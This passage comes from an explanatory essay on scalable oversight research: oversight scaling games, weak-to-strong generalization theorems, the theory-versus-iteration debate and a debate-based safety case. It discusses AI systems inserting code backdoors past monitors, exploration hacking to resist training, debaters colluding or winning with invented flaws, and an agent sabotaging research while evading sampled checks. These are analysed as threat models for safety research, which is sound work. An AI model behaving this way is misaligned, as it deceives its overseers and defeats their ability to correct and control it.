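The tested models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377. No two were 400 points apart, so all four percentages come from extending fitted lines beyond the data. Engels and colleagues also assumed for these estimates that the lines never level off at the top, although the counting game's line did.

Small errors in the lines matter. A Guard with a 10% chance of winning a single game is about 382 points behind the Houdini. If the true gap is 200 points smaller, the Guard's chance is 26%, and if it is 200 points larger, 3%. In an online summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers add that success falls to almost nothing when the gap exceeds about 1,000 points, which is more than three times the range they measured.

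The straight line may not hold for backdoor code. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. Once nearly every backdoor works, the line should therefore flatten, unless stronger models also learn to hide backdoors better.

The debate line may underestimate trained debaters. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' scores to stay level as models improved, because a better liar also faces a better opponent. But they prompted their debaters rather than training them. In Google DeepMind's training runs, a critic with no word limit learned to persuade the judge on almost every problem, so training can raise a debater's score a lot without making the model more capable in general. The line also depends on the questions. The main result uses 20 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built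 around common misconceptions. On another dataset, BoolQ, neither judges' nor debaters' scores rose much with general ability.

Multiplying the chances of success at each step of nested oversight assumes that the steps are independent. But if a Houdini gets past one Guard, the next Guard is a model working against oversight. The experiments did not test whether the steps are independent, because each game was a single step and its result did not affect which model was the next Guard.

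Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their work a small first step. They hope that more realistic games will eventually give risk estimates like those for aircraft and nuclear reactors. If nested oversight fails with probability p each time companies use it, the chance that they keep control through k rounds is (1 − p)^k. With p at 10%, that chance drops below half after seven rounds. The formula is useful, but researchers cannot estimate p from the current games.

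I would trust the slopes more than the percentages. The slopes support the reasonable advice to design oversight so that Guards start ahead and gain more from extra ability than Houdinis do. A proper test of the forecasts would fit the lines to the weaker models only, predict the scores of the strongest, and compare those predictions with the actual scores.

### Why disagreement can measure improvement

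Statistical theory has focused on weak-to-strong training, and it came after the experiments. Burns and colleagues had already noticed that student models gained more when they disagreed more with their supervisors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved a version of this in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024).

Suppose a model gives each code change a risk score, and two changes differ only in their variable names. The correct score for both is 6. The weak teacher scores them 9 and 5, so its average squared error is (3² + 1²)/2 = 5. The strong student recognises that the changes are equivalent, so it must give them the same score, and 7 is the closest it can get to the teacher's labels. Its average squared disagreement with the teacher is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4, and its average squared error is 1. The teacher's error of 5 is therefore the sum of the 4 that the student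 could not copy and the 1 that it did.

For the general case, let f be the truth, w the teacher's answers and s the student's, and let E be the average over all inputs. Expanding the square gives

E(w − f)² = E(w − s)² + E(s − f)² + 2E(w − s)(s − f)

If the last term is never negative, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus their disagreement.

The proof of this uses convexity, which here means that any mixture of two functions the student could learn is also a function it could learn. If the student could learn the truth, it could also learn s + t(f − s), which moves a fraction t of the way from its current answers to the truth. Training chose s because no available function is closer to the teacher's labels, so this move cannot reduce the disagreement:

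−2t E(w − s)(f − s) + t² E(f − s)² ≥ 0

Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero shows that E(w − s)(f − s) is zero or less. Reversing the sign of the second bracket shows that E(w − s)(s − f) is zero or more, which is the missing step.

The convexity condition holds if training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network. Burns and colleagues got larger gains when they trained the whole model, which this theorem does not cover. The theorem also assumes that error is measured as squared error, that the student fits the teacher as well as it can on all possible inputs, and that the student can represent the truth exactly.

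This result depends on that last assumption. If the variable names do matter, and the two changes deserve 8 and 4, the teacher's error is only 1, while the student, still answering 7 and 7, has an error of 5. The disagreement is still 4, but it now measures how much worse the student did than the teacher. Nobody could tell the two cases apart without true labels.

Charikar and colleagues relax the assumptions, but this adds error terms. One grows with the square root of the lowest error the student could reach with true labels. Another is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

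Later work extends the result to the losses that language models use. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) covers classification with cross-entropy. Instead of assuming convexity, it uses mixtures of k strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adapts the proof to KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

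### Using the bound to pick a teacher

The bound suggests choosing the teacher whose error, minus the student's disagreement with that teacher, is smallest. Charikar and colleagues tried this with eight small transformers of different widths, each supervising the same larger model on predicting properties of molecules.

The rule picked the best teacher on two of three datasets. On the third, it picked a teacher whose student had an error of 5.00, while the best student had an error of 3.84. Always choosing the widest teacher would have matched the rule on the first two datasets and done slightly better on the third, with an error of 4.78. Some of the supposed upper limits on the student's squared error were negative, which is impossible, so the neglected error terms must have been large.

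The rule can't be used to forecast the students' gains, because it requires students that are already trained and the teacher's true error. Anyone who has the labels to measure that error can use them to test the students directly. But the experiments do support the theorem as an explanation, since the students' gains closely followed their disagreement with the teachers in most of the tests.

### What simple networks cannot do

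How much better than its teacher can a student get? Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, answer this for two-layer networks whose bottom layer is random and fixed, so that training changes only the top layer. The student is much wider than the teacher. On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, a teacher with error L cannot produce a student with an error below

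¾ L²

A teacher with an error of 0.2 might therefore produce a student with an error of 0.03, but a teacher with an error of 0.9 cannot produce one with an error below about 0.61. A chain of students, each teaching the next, cannot reach an error below ¼ L², where L is the first teacher's error. For the teacher with an error of 0.9, that limit is about 0.2, so repeated teaching cannot produce an excellent supervisor from a nearly useless one.

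The student in this model is wide enough to copy all of the teacher's mistakes, and would if it trained forever. It improves on the teacher only because training stops early. After time t, it has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of each pattern in the labels, where ψ is large for simple patterns and small for complicated ones. At t = 3, it has learned 95% of a pattern with ψ = 1 but only 3% of one with ψ = 0.01. If the truth is simple and the teacher's mistakes are complicated, stopping at this point lets the student learn most of the truth and little of the mistakes.

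In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) work out when the student can get close to the limit. If the truth contains patterns of only one level of complexity, stopping training at the right time reduces the error to the order of L². This result depends on an unproved assumption that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, although simulations agree with it. If the truth mixes simple and complicated patterns, there may be no single stopping time that suits them all, and the student can fall short.

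These limits hold in the theoretical model and may not apply to language models. Wu and Sahai (2024) analyse a classification problem in which the teacher's labels are close to random guesses, yet under some conditions the student still learns to classify almost perfectly. Medvedev and colleagues' limit also no longer holds if the student's top layer starts from pre-training, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues give two conditions for success in that case: pre-training must already have brought the student close enough to the truth, and the teacher's consistent bias must be small compared with how strongly the true task pulls the student towards the right answer.

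Researchers disagree even about what causes the effect. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three existing explanations: greater capacity, stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps the student simple) and early stopping. It then proves that none is necessary, because the number of examples the teacher labels can by itself make a student better than a teacher of the same type, even if both train to the end. A developer who wants a forecast has to know which explanation applies, because stopping early should help under one of them and may do nothing under another.

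### Which errors the student inherits

In the example of the two code changes, the student avoided the part of the teacher's error that it could not represent. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this idea into a formula based on the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers a network computes for each input. If y is the list of true labels for n examples, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the same model trained on true labels is approximately

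‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

P_w keeps the part of the labels that the weak model can express, so I − P_w leaves the weak model's error. P_s then keeps the part of that error that the strong model can express and will copy.

In their example, the weak model receives the true answer mixed with noise and has an error of 0.4. The strong model can represent the answer but not that noise, so it reproduces 0.16 of that 0.4 and avoids the other 0.24. It fits the weak labels almost perfectly during training, so the improvement does not come from early stopping.

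Researchers can calculate the size of P_s(I − P_w) without true labels because it does not depend on y. Xue and colleagues compared it with students' errors in three settings: 150 small transformers supervising a molecular model, 22 text-embedding models supervising another, and 28 smaller language models supervising Qwen-7B. It correlated strongly with the student's error in all three, even though the theory does not strictly apply to the last, where fine-tuning changed the whole student. In the molecular tests, it also distinguished between teachers more finely than model size did.

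This is the best evidence that such a formula can rank supervisors before the student trains. However, it is a correlation that the researchers calculated after seeing the results, using some settings that the theory does not fix. The formula ranks supervisors for one student but does not predict that student's error. A larger obstacle for oversight is that the calculation requires the supervisor's internal representations, which nobody can extract from a human reviewer.

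### Accurate supervisors and useful ones

When a developer has several weak supervisors, such as different AI judges and a few human experts, the most accurate one may not produce the best student. In the earlier example, two equivalent changes both deserve a 6. The teacher who scored them 9 and 5 had an error of 5 and produced a student with an error of 1. A teacher who scores both 8 has a smaller error, 4, but the student can copy all of it and also ends up with an error of 4.

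Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for a linear student and squared error, a supervisor's value depends only on what is left of its errors after the student filters them. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors both have an average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

They also found that, in general, a developer cannot identify the better supervisor without true labels. They constructed two situations with identical inputs, supervisors' answers and trained students, but different true labels. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student worse than that supervisor by 1 in one situation and better by 3 in the other. Any method that uses only unlabelled data does no better than a coin flip in at least one of the two.

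Xue and colleagues could rank teachers without labels because their weak models had all learned from true labels by a known method, which supplies some of the missing information. Li and Cai show that knowing the supervisors' training rules reduces what a developer still has to find out. Those rules are usually unknown for AI judges and human experts.

Even a few true labels can help a lot in deciding how much weight to give each supervisor. With m supervisors, the expected loss from weighting them imperfectly is at most about v(m − 1)/n, where n is the number of true labels and v bounds their average squared size. With five supervisors, v = 1 and 100 labels, that is 0.04. This bound does not depend on the student's complexity. For the reviewer with 40,000 lines of code, this suggests having experts check a small random sample thoroughly and using the results to decide which AI judges to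 trust. But the sample may contain no example of a rare fault, such as a missing permission check, in which case it can't show which judges catch that fault.

Li and Cai tested their formulas only on synthetic data. In one set of simulations, they predicted how many true labels a developer would need to tell which supervisors help. They fitted no constants, and every prediction was within 6%. The match is impressive, but the simulated data met the theory's conditions by design. In another set, they ranked supervisors by accuracy and by value to the student. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 when errors pointed in all directions equally and 0.34 when they had more structure. They leave open how often real supervisors resemble the second case. Goel and colleagues' experiments with language models suggest that some do, since gains depended on both the supervisor's accuracy and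 how its knowledge complemented the student's.

### Theory without an opponent

Theorists proved that debate could work before anyone had trained language models to debate, and their guarantees hold whatever strategy an opponent uses. Weak-to-strong theory explains an effect that experimenters had already seen, and it does not include an opponent. It assumes that the teacher's errors are fixed before the student trains, and that the student fits the teacher's labels as well as its design and training allow. A student that knew the right answer and chose to give another would violate the assumptions of every weak-to-strong theorem in this group.

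The disagreement bound predicts that weak supervision will work less well as models get better at predicting what their supervisors will say, unless developers stop training early or give the student some reason to disagree. In the theorem, a student that can represent all of its teacher's mistakes and trains to the end ends up agreeing with its teacher completely, so its gain is zero. This supports Burns and colleagues' worry about models that imitate their supervisors too well. Researchers could test the prediction on current models by training a student to imitate its weak teacher on unrelated questions, then measuring whether its PGR on the task itself falls.

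## Arguments for each style, and safety cases that use both

Any forecast based on current models assumes that later models will behave roughly the same way. Theorists want proofs mainly because they think this assumption could fail just when people most need it to hold.

### The case for theory

A developer can watch a model during training and in tests the developer designs, but the model is then used for long tasks in the outside world, where nobody controls the conditions. Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving co-founded, wants principled reasons to expect good behaviour in the first setting to carry over to the second. In its launch statement, Resolution calls most AI companies' approaches "essentially reactive" because they work but give no insight into when they will stop working.

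Suppose the coding agent makes 10,000 test changes and none has a serious flaw. We can then be 95% confident that the true rate of serious flaws is below about 3 in 10,000, but only for changes like the ones in the test. If next year's agent writes code that its reviewers no longer understand, the figure doesn't apply to it, and nothing in the old test results would show this.

A theorem comes with a list of conditions, such as the requirement in doubly-efficient debate that people can check the reasoning step by step. Researchers can test each condition on a new model before they rely on the protocol.

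RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, argues for theory by analogy with cryptography. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, along with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety systems team to start it. Early codes were ad hoc, and people kept breaking and patching them. The field changed when researchers defined security precisely and invented schemes that met the definitions under stated assumptions. The founders accept that testing is crucial for finding failures, but point out that it cannot rule out a whole class of them.

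The analogy to cryptography works better for definitions than for assumptions. A cryptographer typically assumes that some mathematical problem is hard, and anyone can try to solve it. A debate theorist assumes something about what training does to a neural network and how people judge arguments. Both can change with the next model or group of raters, so researchers have to keep checking these assumptions.

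Resolution hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees. If the assumptions hold, the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low once quantities such as training time and data are large enough. "Large enough" can mean very large, as with the twenty million human judgements in the printed version of doubly-efficient debate.

More recently, the founders have also argued that researchers need good ways to screen out false progress, because AI agents can now produce ideas and run experiments faster than people can evaluate them. In the launch statement, they write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". In Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, they add that theoretical research has more sources of ground truth than work that only tries to raise a metric.

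This is right about one kind of error. A proof checker will reject an invalid step however plausible it looks, whereas a model can score well on a benchmark by using a trick. But the checker cannot verify that the theorem describes real training, and proofs that only people have read can be wrong, as the correction to prover-estimator debate showed. The founders say that their theories will be toy versions of reality, and that an experiment could increase confidence even in a formal proof.

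Resolution's grant from a philanthropic funder is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution plans to spend some of it on small and medium-sized experiments but not on large training runs, so it will need a company's help to test whether its assumptions hold in the models companies release.

The 2025 research agenda of Irving's former team at the UK AI Security Institute combines the two styles. The team writes out an argument that a system would be safe, looks for the steps that lack support, and turns them into separate problems for specialists. Some of these problems need a theorem and others need an experiment.

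### Irving and Yudkowsky

Some people who distrust experiments on current models don't think theory will fill the gap either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superhuman AI for decades, debated Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, holding a hand low for slight disagreement and high for strong.

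Yudkowsky began by claiming that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could achieve superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They went on to discuss how Resolution's work is supposed to help, and then scalable oversight in depth.

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky raised two objections that apply directly to debate. One is that people cannot check the plans of a system that understands the subject far better than they do. The other is that setting AI systems against each other stops working once they can reason about each other well enough to cooperate.

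Debate theory answers the first objection only for plans that break down into steps a person can judge. The second is harder to answer because the theorems assume that the debaters don't cooperate, and a better proof about the game won't help if they do.

Resolution's published position is less optimistic than Irving's raised hand might suggest. Its founders know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue many at once. They also chose to stay outside the companies partly so they could raise the alarm if they find only obstacles.

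A portfolio of approaches helps less when they are likely to fail together. Five independent approaches that each have a 20% chance of working give a 67% chance that at least one does. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance may be little better than 20%. Yudkowsky's claim about institutions implies a common cause of failure, since a company in a hurry could misuse any of the five.

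Christiano, who co-wrote the first debate paper and recently joined OpenAI's board, is also doubtful about individual methods. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems themselves will work out a solution, which makes it even more important that people can tell good AI research from bad.

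### The case for iteration

Practitioners reply that theorists can list only the conditions they think of. The debate theorems, for example, had no condition about solvers that impersonate the judge. If experimenters had waited for a complete theory before training any debaters, they would probably still not know about this problem.

OpenAI made this a principle in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), saying that it treats safety as a science and learns from iterative deployment rather than from theoretical principles alone. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that methods such as debate and Constitutional AI only work on large models, so researchers need access to such models to develop them properly. Carro and colleagues' results with AI judges fit this claim, since debate misled the small Gemma model far more than the larger ones.

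Speed also favors empirical iteration. In the experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, so one chip could try nearly 50 methods a day. A theorist may spend months on one proof, and more than another year passed before anyone corrected the prover-estimator theorem.

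The automated researchers did no better when they started from ideas that experienced people had proposed. This fits the earlier suggestion by Wen and colleagues that a variety of ideas may matter more than research taste. If an agent can easily try fifty ideas, being able to pick the best one in advance matters less.

Research still needs judgement, however, even when attempts take little effort. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without gaming them. Choosing what to measure also takes taste, and a poor choice now does more damage because hundreds of agents may optimise for it before anyone notices.

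It is also unclear how much of this case applies to scalable oversight. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose deception, jailbreaks and similar failures because public benchmarks can measure them, and they give scalable oversight as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a short forum post in favour of handing measurable safety problems to AI, frmsaul (2026) similarly concedes that some problems are difficult to turn into a number, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

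Weak-to-strong test beds make progress on oversight measurable, but only on questions where someone knows the answers. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 was an early sign that a good score may not carry over to production.

Both camps cite Bowkis and colleagues' *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which warns that an automated researcher is most dangerous on tasks where people judge its work badly, because its mistakes go unnoticed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner conclude that automation is comparatively safe where an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works. Resolution concludes that researchers need theory as a second filter. These conclusions are compatible, since one is about which problems to automate first and the other is about the problems that remain.

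Some people at the companies share the theorists' worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) writes that he thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection over what a typical person would. Yet he remains very worried about future models, so he evidently doesn't think that success so far settles the matter.

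The best defense of iteration comes from Google DeepMind, the company most associated with debate theory. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues (2025), assumes that AI abilities will not jump suddenly relative to the computing power and research effort behind them. If that holds, developers can test their methods on each generation of AI and discover flawed assumptions as they appear. The plan includes debate as one way to help people supervise systems that outperform them.

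If progress is gradual, a method that is about to fail should show signs of trouble first. But gradual change helps only if somebody can see it. Anyone without the true answers would have thought Kenton and colleagues' baseline was steadily improving.

### A safety case that needs both

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and aircraft. In May 2025, Buhl, Pfau, Irving and colleagues published a sketch of a safety case based on debate.

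The setting is an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to make it honest, and keeps training it while it works. Four claims together are supposed to show that this is safe.

| Claim | Support from theorems | Support from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the debate game | Good strategies exist, but training may not find them | Some, from short debates |
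| Being good at the game means being mostly honest | Strong, if the assumptions hold | Mixed |
| The agent stays honest while in use | None for neural networks | None yet from debate |
| The setting can tolerate some errors | None | None yet |

The first claim is about training, which the debate theorems do not cover. A model could resist learning the honest strategy by avoiding the behaviour that training would reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Suppose a model gives the honest answer to a kind of question once in a million attempts, and training samples 100,000 attempts. There is a 90% chance that the honest answer never comes up, in which case training cannot reinforce it.

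Buhl and colleagues therefore require guarantees about exploration, which nobody has for large language models. The closest evidence is Kenton and colleagues' test with a solver told to give wrong answers. That solver still gave right answers often enough for training to find them, but a model that hid its ability more consistently might not.

Theorems, such as the one for prover-estimator debate, contribute most to the second claim. The sketch came out a month before the first version of that theorem, and a correction has since narrowed the range of arguments the theorem covers efficiently. Research findings may be a difficult case, because a good researcher often relies on a hunch that has little independent support. The training experiments had mixed results, since debate kept solutions accurate for longer but critics also learned to win with invented flaws.

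For the third claim, the company keeps running debates on some of the agent's work and training on the results. Suppose debates examine one answer in a hundred, chosen at random. An agent that suddenly became dishonest would give, on average, 99 dishonest answers before a debate examined one, and probably many more before training changed its behaviour. The published debate experiments trained their models and then stopped, so they don't show how quickly continued training would correct such an agent.

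The fourth claim covers how many bad actions it would take to cause serious harm and how likely the agent is to take that many. Suppose a project involves 10,000 actions, the agent is dishonest in 0.1% of them, and sabotage would take 50 dishonest actions. If dishonest actions occur independently, the project will have about ten, and the chance of reaching 50 is far below one in a trillion. But an agent that is honest throughout 999 projects and dishonest throughout the next has the same average rate of dishonesty, and its chance of sabotaging a given project is one in a thousand.

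Average honesty is therefore not enough, and researchers would also have to show that the errors do not cluster. A company also cannot use a theorem to determine how many bad actions its own research process would survive. A single missing permission check in a large code change may be too many. Buhl and colleagues recognise this limit and discuss high-stakes settings separately.

The sketch is useful because it puts results from both styles in one argument, which makes the gap between them easy to see. The theorems mostly address the second claim, but a company using the argument now would have the most trouble supporting the third and fourth. Those claims depend on experiments in a working company, which theorists and researchers with small test beds can't easily run.

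### Are companies using these protocols?

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) states that, as of October 2026, there was "no documented case" of a frontier company using scalable oversight protocols in production. The paper is on a different subject and makes this claim in passing, with little support beyond a reference to Google DeepMind's 2024 debate experiments, so the claim deserves a closer look.

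The claim seems correct for debate. Google DeepMind has published training experiments but has not announced that it trains any released model with debate. No company has announced that it uses prover-estimator debate or the single-AI proofs.

The statement is harder to defend if AI feedback counts as scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues' definition covers any way of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI partly as a way to supervise such systems, and several companies have documented their use of AI judges in training. One could object that an AI judge counts as scalable oversight only when people could not have done the judging themselves, and otherwise just saves labour. The published accounts rarely include the difficulty of the judged tasks, so they don't settle whether these judges meet that stricter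 test.

OpenAI provides the closest thing to a counterexample. In June 2024 it described CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in ChatGPT's code. People who reviewed code with its help outperformed people without help 60% of the time, and OpenAI said it was starting to build similar models into the process people use to label training data. Such a critic acts as one of the two debaters in a debate, with the human as judge. However, the announcement only shows what OpenAI intended, not how widely it went on to use such critics.

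Companies also publish little about how they train their models, so a lack of documents describing a method is weak evidence that nobody uses it. It is better evidence that no company relies on debate in a public argument for safety, since a company that did would have good reason to describe it.

Meanwhile, companies have adopted a looser kind of AI oversight because they have too much work to check. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher described having little choice but to ask one copy of a model to read what another had written.

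This resembles the case of the reviewer with 40,000 lines of code, except that the second model has no set rules, no opponent and no reward for finding a flaw. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of work will overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. If so, companies will need protocols that save human effort before they need protocols for superhuman reasoning, and the guarantees about the number of human judgements are more relevant to them than those about extremely powerful debaters.

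Bodkin and colleagues propose a simpler approach in the meantime, in which independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, development of that work would stop until they could. Like spot checks on a robust task, a few of these audits should be enough to detect a general loss of understanding. They would usually miss a single bad change, because the auditors would have to happen to pick it.
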